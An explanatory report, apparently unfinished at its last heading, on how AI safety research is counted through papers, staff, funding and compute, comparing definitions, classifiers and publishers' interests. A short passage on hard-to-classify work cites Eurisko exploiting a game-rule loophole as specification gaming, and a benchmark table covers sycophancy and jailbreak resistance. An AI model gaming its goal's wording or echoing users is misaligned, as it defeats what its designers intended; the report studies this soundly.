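# Measuring AI safety research: what published counts of papers, people, money and compute show

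## The figures and who publishes them

AI safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while capabilities research is meant to make those systems do more or cost less. Investors, universities, advocacy groups, volunteers and the AI companies themselves publish figures on how many safety papers appear, how many people do the research, and how much money and computing power goes into it. Most readers want these figures so they can compare safety work with capabilities work and see whether the gap is growing.

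Donors want figures to help them decide where another grant would do some good. The volunteer who compiled *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an early tally of budgets, counted money because it seemed easier to assess than other things about the field, and hoped the tally would show the field's priorities and blind spots. Job seekers find headcounts in career advice. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on, has published an estimate of how many people work on reducing the risk from AI, and a smaller number makes the case for joining them look stronger. Policymakers and regulators read the big annual reports. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, senior officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to its work. Journalists report the figures to a general audience. When an advocacy group graded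 nine AI companies on safety in July 2026, Axios published the grades in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and briefly described how the group had graded the companies.

### The terms

Nobody can directly observe how much safety research the world does, so people publish indicators, which are figures used as stand-ins for it. Input indicators measure what goes into research, such as money, staff or computing power, and output indicators measure what comes out, such as papers. At Harbour AI, an invented company that trains its own models, the research payroll is an input and the papers it posts online are an output. A donor probably cares whether Harbour's systems end up less likely to hurt someone, not about the payroll or the papers for their own sake.

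On 31 December, Harbour has eight people working on safety. Four work on it full time, and four spend half their week on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it, so Harbour has eight safety researchers by headcount and six by FTE.

The scope of a count is the set of organisations, topics and dates it covers. Suppose two of Harbour's six FTE test whether its models would help someone build a biological weapon. Someone counting only work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their designers intend, would record four FTE for Harbour. People in the field disagree about which topics to include, and a count is hard to use if its scope isn't given.

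The safety share is safety work divided by all AI research work, in a stated unit. The choice of unit can change the answer a good deal, as Harbour's invented books show. (Research compute is the computing power that a company spends on research and development, as distinct from serving customers.)

| Unit | Safety | All AI research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, FTE on 31 December | 6 | 40 | 15% |
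| Spending over the year | $3 million | $40 million | 7.5% |
| Research compute over the year, chip-hours | 500,000 | 10 million | 5% |
| Papers over the year | 12 | 30 | 40% |

All four shares describe the same company in the same year. The share of papers is high because Harbour publishes its safety work and keeps most of its capabilities work private. The share of compute is low because Harbour's big training experiments use far more chips than its studies of finished models. Two people could therefore put Harbour's safety share at 40% and 5% while agreeing on all the facts.

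The table also mixes stocks, which are amounts at one moment, with flows, which are amounts over a period. Harbour's six FTE is a stock, and the $3 million it spent over the year, $2 million on pay and $1 million on compute, is a flow. In a field that grows quickly, it is easy to make a sizeable error by dividing a year's spending by the number of staff at the end of the year. If Harbour's safety team grew evenly from two FTE in January to six in December, it averaged four over the year, at $500,000 each in pay. Dividing the year's pay by the December staff would give about $333,000 each, which is a third too low.

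Funding counts can record a five-year grant entirely in the year it is awarded or spread it over the five years. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted money when the work was done, wherever possible.

### The publishers

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck covering AI research, industry, politics and safety. The investor Nathan Benaich has published it since 2018, working with fellow investor Ian Hogarth through 2022. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition with a separate section on safety. Benaich and Hogarth reviewed research papers, industry surveys, financial reports and funding news for that edition, according to *AI’s Year in Review*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

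Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies. In *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the series, he calls the report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but he still has a stake of his own. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) illustrates the year's progress partly with companies he has invested in, including Wayve and Profluent, and discloses those investments. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, DeepLearning.AI's write-up of the 2025 edition, mentions that he acknowledges conflicts of interest but does not specify them. An AI investor benefits from excitement about AI, but it is harder to see what he would gain from a safety headcount that is too high or too low, so carelessness is probably a bigger worry than bias in his safety figures.

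Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly report of about 400 pages. Most of its safety coverage is in a chapter on "responsible AI", and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) also covers privacy and other legal concerns. The staff turn data from outside suppliers into charts and text. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google on the steering committee that oversees the project, though most members are academics. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), an outside wiki's digest of the report, names Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as supporting partners. Companies that the report measures therefore help to fund and steer it. The institute still describes the index as independent,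 and the mix of backers means that no single company controls its funding.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory is a free data platform that the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in 2022. It publishes its paper counts in the *Research Almanac*, a dashboard of research trends by topic, country and institution. The Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the two-step method. CSET staff first read research articles and marked each one as AI safety or not, refining their definition over several rounds. They then built a classifier, a program that learned from the staff's labels and now labels far more articles than anyone could read. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, the counts are estimates, cover only work with an English title or abstract, and leave out everything that companies and armies never publish.

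The Observatory's interest comes from its funding. CSET named Open Philanthropy as its main funder when it announced an agreement that took CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million. The volunteer-compiled *AI safety funder bulletin* calls Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, "by far" the largest funder of AI safety work. One grant-maker has supported two of the tools outsiders use to measure a field that it has itself built up. A classifier leaves little room to nudge a paper count in a funder's favour from one year to the next. But people choose the definition behind the classifier, and a broad definition makes the field look bigger.

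The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives grades, whereas the other publishers give counts. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded every company in six areas, using their own judgment to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The grading is based on 37 indicators, only two of which concern research itself. One covers a company's own technical safety research, and the other covers its support for safety research elsewhere.

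In a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says its aim is "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Bad grades create more of that pressure than middling ones, which is a reason to look closely at how strict the standards are. One of the 37 indicators also gives companies credit for taking part in the institute's own survey. However, an outside panel sets the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence behind them in long appendices that anyone can check.

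Volunteers do much of the counting of people and grants, and post the results on forums connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. The fullest recent example is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese lists organisations, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each devotes to safety, and adds them up, with separate lists for technical work and for policy, governance and advocacy. In an earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he explains that he used FTE to measure research capacity, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one researcher. That post uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, whatever their job title.

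Such volunteers tend to belong to the community they count and to want it to grow. As members, they know things outsiders don't, such as which small groups still exist, but they may also include a borderline group because they know and like its work. Readers correct them in the comments, which is quick and public but depends on who happens to comment.

The last group of publishers is the frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only they can see their own payrolls and computing logs. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI now performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic said it published the figures for public visibility, at a time when its chief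 executive was calling for frontier companies to slow down together. The company has a policy to promote and a reputation to protect, and it chooses which week to measure and what to count as safety. Readers have to take its word for the figures until outside evaluators report. Anthropic says it plans to give such evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor metrics like these.

### First-hand and repeated figures

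A figure is first-hand if its publisher counted, measured or estimated it, and repeated if the publisher took it from somebody else. Anthropic's compute split, the Observatory's paper counts and McAleese's totals are all first-hand. The Future of Life Institute's grades are first-hand as judgements, although the panel bases them largely on what companies have written about themselves.

The two annual reports mostly repeat figures that others have published. In the launch text of *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth said their purpose was to "compile and analyze" the most interesting things they had seen. The AI Index thanks seven organisations for data, including LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and the research group Epoch AI. However, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) included the series' first survey of people who use AI at work, and is the original source for those answers.

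When an annual report takes a figure from another source, the figure is at most as reliable as that source, and details may be lost in copying. An editor finds a number in a paper, a company post or a database, shortens the description to fit a slide, often redraws the chart, and publishes it months later. A good editor leaves out weak numbers and asks researchers to review drafts, but can seldom repeat the count. In his launch essay, *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) cites the share of Anthropic's model research that Claude leads and links to Anthropic's own page. A reader can confirm in a minute that Benaich copied the number correctly, but neither the reader nor Benaich can confirm that Anthropic counted correctly.

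Time limits the checking too. Benaich advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days on the 2026 edition, with fact-checking as one of several tasks. If that edition is as long as the 2025 deck, which had 300 slides, the assistant would have less than an hour per slide for all tasks, though Benaich and his staff also put in their own hours.

Someone who wants to know what interests lie behind a chart in the AI Index has to look up Stanford's partners, then the data supplier, and then the supplier's clients. Epoch AI supplies data to both annual reports, and its *Support us* page lists past projects for the AI developers xAI and Anthropic and for an investment arm of Sequoia Capital. Epoch also states there that it does not lobby or push any position on AI policy, and nothing about those projects suggests that its data are wrong.

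The details usually lost in copying are a figure's scope, its date or the name of whoever made the estimate. Anthropic's compute split covered a single week, 13 to 20 July. A news item published five weeks after its release, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), gives the exact dates in its text, but its headline, the part people remember and pass on, mentions only the month. The 2022 launch text of the State of AI Report gives an estimated number of safety researchers at large AI labs without naming the estimator. Revisions also get lost. Epoch keeps adding older models to the database from which the AI Index takes its counts of notable AI models, so the count for a past year can differ between two editions. A reader who compares last year's printed number with this year's may mistake these additions for growth.

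Published figures can also match because they share a source. A reader commenting on McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, looked into two published headcounts for the field, one in an introduction to effective altruism and one in the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, and found the same number in both. The introduction cited several sources, including AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety. As far as the commenter could tell, the profile relied on AI Watch alone. Anyone who saw the number in both places would have had some reason to think that two teams had counted independently, when much or all of the evidence came from one list.

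## What counts as AI safety research

Anyone who counts AI safety research must first decide which papers, people or projects belong to it. Published counts do this in four main ways: by a paper's topic, by a rubric (a written marking scheme) that a language model applies, by the label on an organisation or team, or by a project's purpose. All four would probably include research on stopping an AI system from helping to build a weapon, but they differ over work that a company might do anyway to improve its product.

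### The four rules

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) identifies AI safety research by topic, counting articles that focus on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Safety has to be the article's main subject and has to bear directly on how a system behaves in use. A paper on making AI models more accurate in general probably doesn't count, even though accuracy helps reliability. If developers haven't stated what a system is for, ETO assumes they didn't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a self-driving car that kills someone has failed at its job. Side effects have to follow directly from what the system does, which excludes a paper on how widespread use of AI might one day destabilise governments.

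Topics that normally qualify include robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, monitoring and control, testing in deployment, and AI that works well with people. Most work on protecting privacy in machine learning is excluded, as are research agendas, studies of the field itself and arguments about what fairness means. Policy papers are less likely to qualify, as are papers that base their argument on better scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

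ETO trained its classifier on rough labels produced by a combined set of labelling functions, not directly on the articles that staff had labelled. The functions are rules of thumb based on keywords, publication year and similar clues. ETO tested them on a set of articles that included the staff-labelled ones and kept those with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a function flagged were about safety. It then checked the trained classifier on a separate set of articles. The 74% minimum applies to each function, not to the finished classifier. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, a post on its results, ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives.

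CSET, ETO's parent centre, had earlier used a narrower definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be. Toner and Acharya used keywords to find 42 clusters of papers linked by citations. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in all, and dropped any in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers looked relevant. They left out one cluster on language models that was especially hard to classify, because it mixed work on how the models represent language with work on building better ones. Language models have since become a main subject of safety research, so excluding such a cluster today would leave out a good part of the field.

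The rubric comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a study of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads each title and abstract and puts the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning frontier risks and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
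- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only papers in the AI safety class count. The model also assigns each of them one of 17 subdomains and a score on a 7-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. A reader could use the score to drop marginal papers. The five largest subdomains, which hold 81% of the 2,328 safety papers, are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points; 286) and safeguards (199). The other twelve are scalable oversight (supervising systems more able than their supervisors; 164), dangerous-capability evaluations (55), monitoring (53), multi-agent safety (45), scheming and deception (34), agent foundations (27), policy and governance (26), control (9), strategy and forecasting (8), model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study; 5), biorisk (3) and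 AI welfare (2).

Volunteers who count people mostly go by label. An organisation gets onto a list like Stephen McAleese's largely because it calls itself a safety organisation or because people in the field think of it as one. Inside a big company, the label is membership of the safety team. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by a research consultancy, tabulates the safety team's share of all staff at each company. Labels are quick to apply and don't require judging anyone's work. But they leave out a product engineer who spends the year on safety and include a safety researcher who spends a month speeding up training code.

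Finally, a company can sort its own projects by purpose. Anthropic must have done some of this for its one-week split of research compute, which put safety at about 6%, according to EconoTimes. This method comes closest to the everyday meaning of safety research, which also depends on purpose. However, outsiders can't observe a project's purpose, a project may have several, and a company has some reason to put the most flattering one first.

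These rules identify different groups of researchers. ETO's *AI safety* page lists Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua universities as publishing the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Its ten leading companies include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances. In the conference study, MATS (a training programme for new safety researchers), the Montreal institute Mila and Google DeepMind led the most safety papers. The definitions explain only part of this difference, because the study searched for a prepared list of safety organisations.

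### Hard cases

Seven kinds of work are difficult to place:

- **Training from human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly.
- **Interpretability:** researchers study what happens inside a model.
- **Jailbreak resistance:** developers harden a model against prompts written to get round its safety training.
- **Fairness:** researchers look for unequal treatment of different groups and try to correct it.
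- **Hallucination:** researchers try to stop a model from stating falsehoods as fact.
- **Dangerous-capability tests:** testers check whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon.
- **Safety filters:** a separate program screens what goes into or comes out of a product.

In the table, "probably" means that the verdict is inferred from a definition that doesn't mention the case. Verdicts by label depend on who usually does the work, and verdicts by purpose depend on why they do it.

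| Case | Topic (ETO) | Rubric (conference study) | Label (headcounts) | Purpose (company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | In, as alignment | In, if the paper is about alignment | In for a safety team, out for a product team | Depends on the project |
| Interpretability | In | In, but explainable AI is out | Usually in | In, if meant to find or prevent harm |
| Jailbreak resistance | In, as robustness | In | Usually in | In |
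| Fairness | In, except theory about what fairness is | Out | Usually out | In, if the company treats discrimination as a harm to prevent |
| Hallucination | Probably in, unless the paper is about accuracy in general | Out | Usually out | Depends on the project |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Probably in | In | Usually in | In |
| Safety filters | Probably in | In, as safeguards | Depends on the team | In, though running a filter isn't research |

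The two paper counts differ on whether fairness is part of AI safety, and probably on whether hallucination is. These topics are the best place to start when comparing the totals, after allowing for the different sets of papers they cover.

The conference study counts interpretability research that reverse-engineers a model's inner workings as safety, but puts explainable AI, which also tries to show why a model gave a certain answer, in a separate class with truthfulness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, point out that "mechanistic interpretability" is a recent name and that people did similar work for years under the heading of explainable AI. An author's choice of words could therefore determine how the language model classifies a borderline paper.

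Safety filters matter more to counts of money and compute than to counts of papers. Several lists of safety research include them. *The Guardrail*, a website that sorts new papers with a language model, has filters on inputs and outputs among its ten categories, along with training from human feedback. Arb Research gives such safeguards their own heading, with six papers, in *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. But a company may run its filters on every customer request, and if it counts that compute as safety research, its safety share rises even if it does no new experiments.

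All four rules miss some relevant research. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a forum post, gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Safety researchers now treat this as an early case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. Eurisko would not count under any of the four rules, because Lenat was studying how programs search for solutions, and safety was not the main subject, the purpose or the organisation's label.

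### Broad and narrow definitions

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They think recent discussion ties it too closely to existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This may make researchers who care about safety for other reasons feel shut out. It may also lead the public to believe that safety is only about such scenarios, and people who doubt the scenarios may then resist safety measures altogether. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of existing safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They don't want to play down existential risk, which they consider a significant subject for research and policy.

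Their evidence is a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. That gave them about 2,800 papers, which they screened down to 383 and sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

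The review shows that plenty of everyday safety work exists. It also shows that the people who do this work see it as safety work, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. It is weaker evidence about what share of safety research this work makes up. A search for "robust" is bound to find a lot of research on noisy data, and, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the databases leave out most preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on extreme risks appears.

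The argument for a narrow definition is that if AI could kill most people alive, research matters mainly for how much it lowers that chance, and a better way of handling mislabelled photographs lowers it very little. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* takes roughly this view. Its compiler started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out and read the ones that were clearly about safety. The database grew to nearly 4,000 papers. The compiler thought most of them were not substantive, because academics gain by publishing novel papers that others cite, whether or not these make a catastrophe less likely. The post calls the number of papers "pretty depressing" when set against "the amount it's helping us not die". This is one newcomer's impression, not a measurement. A commenter also wanted to distinguish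 aligning today's models from aligning a system far more intelligent than people.

Broad and narrow counts are useful to different people. A regulator who wants to know whether anyone is studying the faults of AI in hospitals needs the broad count. A donor worried about extinction could easily conclude from the same count that plenty of researchers work on that risk, when most of those counted work on other problems.

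The narrow definition is harder to apply. The team behind the conference study would have liked to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but observed that language models judge this poorly and that people's judgements can conflict too. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* accepted papers on a broad range of topics. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 to researchers who could explain how their own work related to existential risk. Asking researchers can work for a prize, but someone compiling a count can't ask thousands of them for an explanation, and researchers with money at stake will tend to find a connection.

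Subtracting work on fairness and noisy data from ETO's broad total would not give the narrow field, because ETO leaves out research agendas, indirect effects on society and much policy work, all of which people worried about extreme risks may consider important. The conference study is narrower than ETO on fairness and truthfulness, but it has categories for governance, forecasting and the theory of agents.

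### Work that serves both ends

Suppose Harbour AI, an invented company, pays people to rate its assistant's answers and trains the assistant on the ratings. The assistant now refuses more dangerous requests and writes better code, because the raters liked both. A single project has made the assistant safer and more capable.

Companies do such training on a large scale. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts it as a branch of safety research, under "iterative alignment", and puts its staff at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". These people work in post-training teams, which adjust a model after its main training. Yet the review's table of companies puts the safety team below 5% of staff at every company listed. The decision to include or exclude post-training could change a headcount of safety researchers more than any error in counting the people.

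Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for an empirical way to separate safety from capability in *Safetywashing*, their term for misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. They reasoned that if models do better on a safety benchmark simply by becoming more capable, a good score is poor evidence of separate safety work.

They began with scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. The correlation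 is 100% when the two rankings match, about 0% when they are unrelated, and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They also correlated safety scores with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. The table shows some of their results, all scored so that higher means safer.

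| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
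| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with general ability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Among the hard cases, benchmarks for human preference and truthfulness had this problem, while those for jailbreak resistance and most measures of bias did not. The study did not test interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

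Among ordinary models, a poor score on the weapons-knowledge benchmark mostly reflects the model's capability, because the correlation of −87.5% is as strong as any of the positive ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, and they are right that a bigger model would score worse on it. But the benchmark becomes informative about safety when a developer removes the dangerous knowledge and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

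Results could also depend on the choice of measure within one subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. If a model gives answers with confidence c, and a share p of them are right, its Brier score is

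(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Here (p − c)² is the calibration error, while p(1 − p) depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. But they score 0.24 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated when it isn't. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone.

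One objection is that researchers can hold the model constant. If a new method raises one model's TruthfulQA score, a bigger model can't be the explanation. Ren and colleagues accept that norms for such controls exist but consider them weak. They report that researchers studying corrupted images first used measures that controlled for capability and later drifted away from them. They also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting part of a bias test as a safety result when the test's creators had included that part only as a check on question answering. These are good reasons to distrust a company's published scores, but they are less useful for classifying papers, because a benchmark's correlation across models can't show whether a particular paper made its one model safer.

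The sample was also small and varied. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% before a statistician would normally rule out chance, so there could be a modest link even where the results were "low". Several models came from the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller. The models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which tends to push correlations up. The same benchmarks might reveal more about safety when comparing a handful of leading models with similar abilities. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks as training methods change.

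Ren and colleagues argue that safetywashing arises partly because people treat work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety work by default, which is a problem for any count that relies on labels. They also suspect that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. That would mislead any person or program that classifies papers from the abstract, as the conference study's language model does. The conference study excludes truthfulness from its safety class, which is consistent with the TruthfulQA result. But it includes alignment training and scalable oversight, two areas where Ren and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks mostly measured capability.

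More recent proposals separate capabilities work from other work for a different reason, to limit the computing power that companies spend on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather class a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a capabilities project, and they don't much mind how the definition treats work that needs little compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing jobs in a database and sort them into capabilities and other work. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies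 tried to cheat.

Harbour's human-feedback project would probably count as capabilities work by Westover and Sheffield's reasoning, because it makes the assistant better at writing code. A paper on the project could still count as safety research under ETO's definition.

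## Counting papers

Published estimates of the share of AI papers that are about safety range from about 2% to about 16%. Some of the spread comes from different definitions, and the rest comes from different counting methods. Making a count involves choosing a corpus (the body of papers to search), deciding which papers are about safety, crediting those papers to organisations and funders, and dividing by a total.

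### How a paper count is made

ETO searches a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which it compiles from five databases. The same research often appears as a preprint, posted before peer review, and as a journal article, so a program compares titles, abstracts, references and other details and merges the records that match. ETO dates each article by its earliest version. The databases take time to add new work, so ETO's figures for the latest years are incomplete.

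The 2026 conference study uses a much smaller corpus, the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. The corpus leaves out work published only elsewhere, but anyone can check it against the conferences' lists.

ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to build and test its safety classifier. Other researchers, using the same written definition, independently labelled 256 of those articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. In tests against the human labels, the finished classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall), and 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety had that label (its precision).

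Searching for keywords is a simpler method, but it can count far too many papers as safety research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They first flagged every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which was about half of them. They then used a language model to check the flagged papers, which left 1,178, or 12% of the original set.

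The next step is to assign the papers to countries and organisations. ETO credits an article in full to each author's country and organisation, so a paper by one author in Texas and another in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Strauss and colleagues split the credit, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half a paper. Splitting the credit reduced their count of safety papers from 1,178 to 693, because many authors worked at institutions outside the study, but it hardly changed the safety share.

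The conference study counted each paper under the organisation that led it, which gives Google DeepMind 42 safety papers. Counting every paper with at least one author from an organisation gives Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

The same team searched first pages and acknowledgements for a prepared list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most often acknowledged philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. These numbers are minimums, since the search covered only part of each paper and missed any funder not on the list. An acknowledgement also doesn't show whether a grant paid for a whole project or a small part of it.

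The last step is to divide by a total, and ETO's total includes much applied work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles about AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, ranks seventh among companies in ETO's list of AI publishers. Most of this applied research doesn't try to make AI systems more capable. ETO's figure is therefore a share of all AI papers, and the ratio of safety papers to capabilities papers must be higher. The three conferences mostly publish new methods, so their total is closer to a count of capabilities papers.

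### What the counts show

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gave the total as about 1.2 million articles. Dividing these rounded numbers gives 2.5%, so the exact share was probably just under 2.5% and rounded down to 2%.

Safety's share of AI articles nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, a trend that the six-year average doesn't show. Safety articles grew by 315%, while AI articles as a whole grew by 121%. If both grew at steady rates, the safety share rose from about 1.7% to 3.2%. ETO later counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, which it still described as about 2% of AI research.

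The newest figures, from ETO, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The matching ETO page for all AI research implies about 1.8 million articles, so about 3% of AI articles worldwide are on safety. The table shows the five countries with the most safety articles, with shares calculated from the two pages.

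| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

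Safety research grew faster than AI research in all five. The gap between the United States and China was already present in ETO's first edition, from which Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported safety shares of 5% and 1%. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. If their safety share is as low as that of China's English-language articles, including them would lower the worldwide share.

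The conference study shows a much steeper rise:

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Over all eight years, 2,328 papers (4.2%) were about safety. The share in 2026 was 25 times the share in 2019, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the language model missed nine others that year, the true rise would be about half as large. The increase since 2023, from 1.5% to 8.3%, is more reliable. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which probably matters little because the three conferences have similar shares.

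Established safety organisations and funders account for a minority of this growth. The team could tie 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to an organisation or funder on its list. For 2026, it could tie 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it retrieved, or 16%. Even allowing for the roughly 10% of affiliations the team thinks it missed, most of the recent safety papers come from researchers with no visible link to an established safety organisation or funder.

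Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "responsible AI" papers, which cover privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Its staff searched for keywords in the papers accepted at six conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, and two specialist meetings on ethics and fairness, AIES and FAccT. The count rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, up from 521 the year before. The counts for the four topics add up to 1,756, more than the total, because some papers belong to more than one topic.

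Responsible AI made up between 7.6% and 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, apart from a fall at AAAI from around 13% in 2024.

### Classifier error when safety is rare

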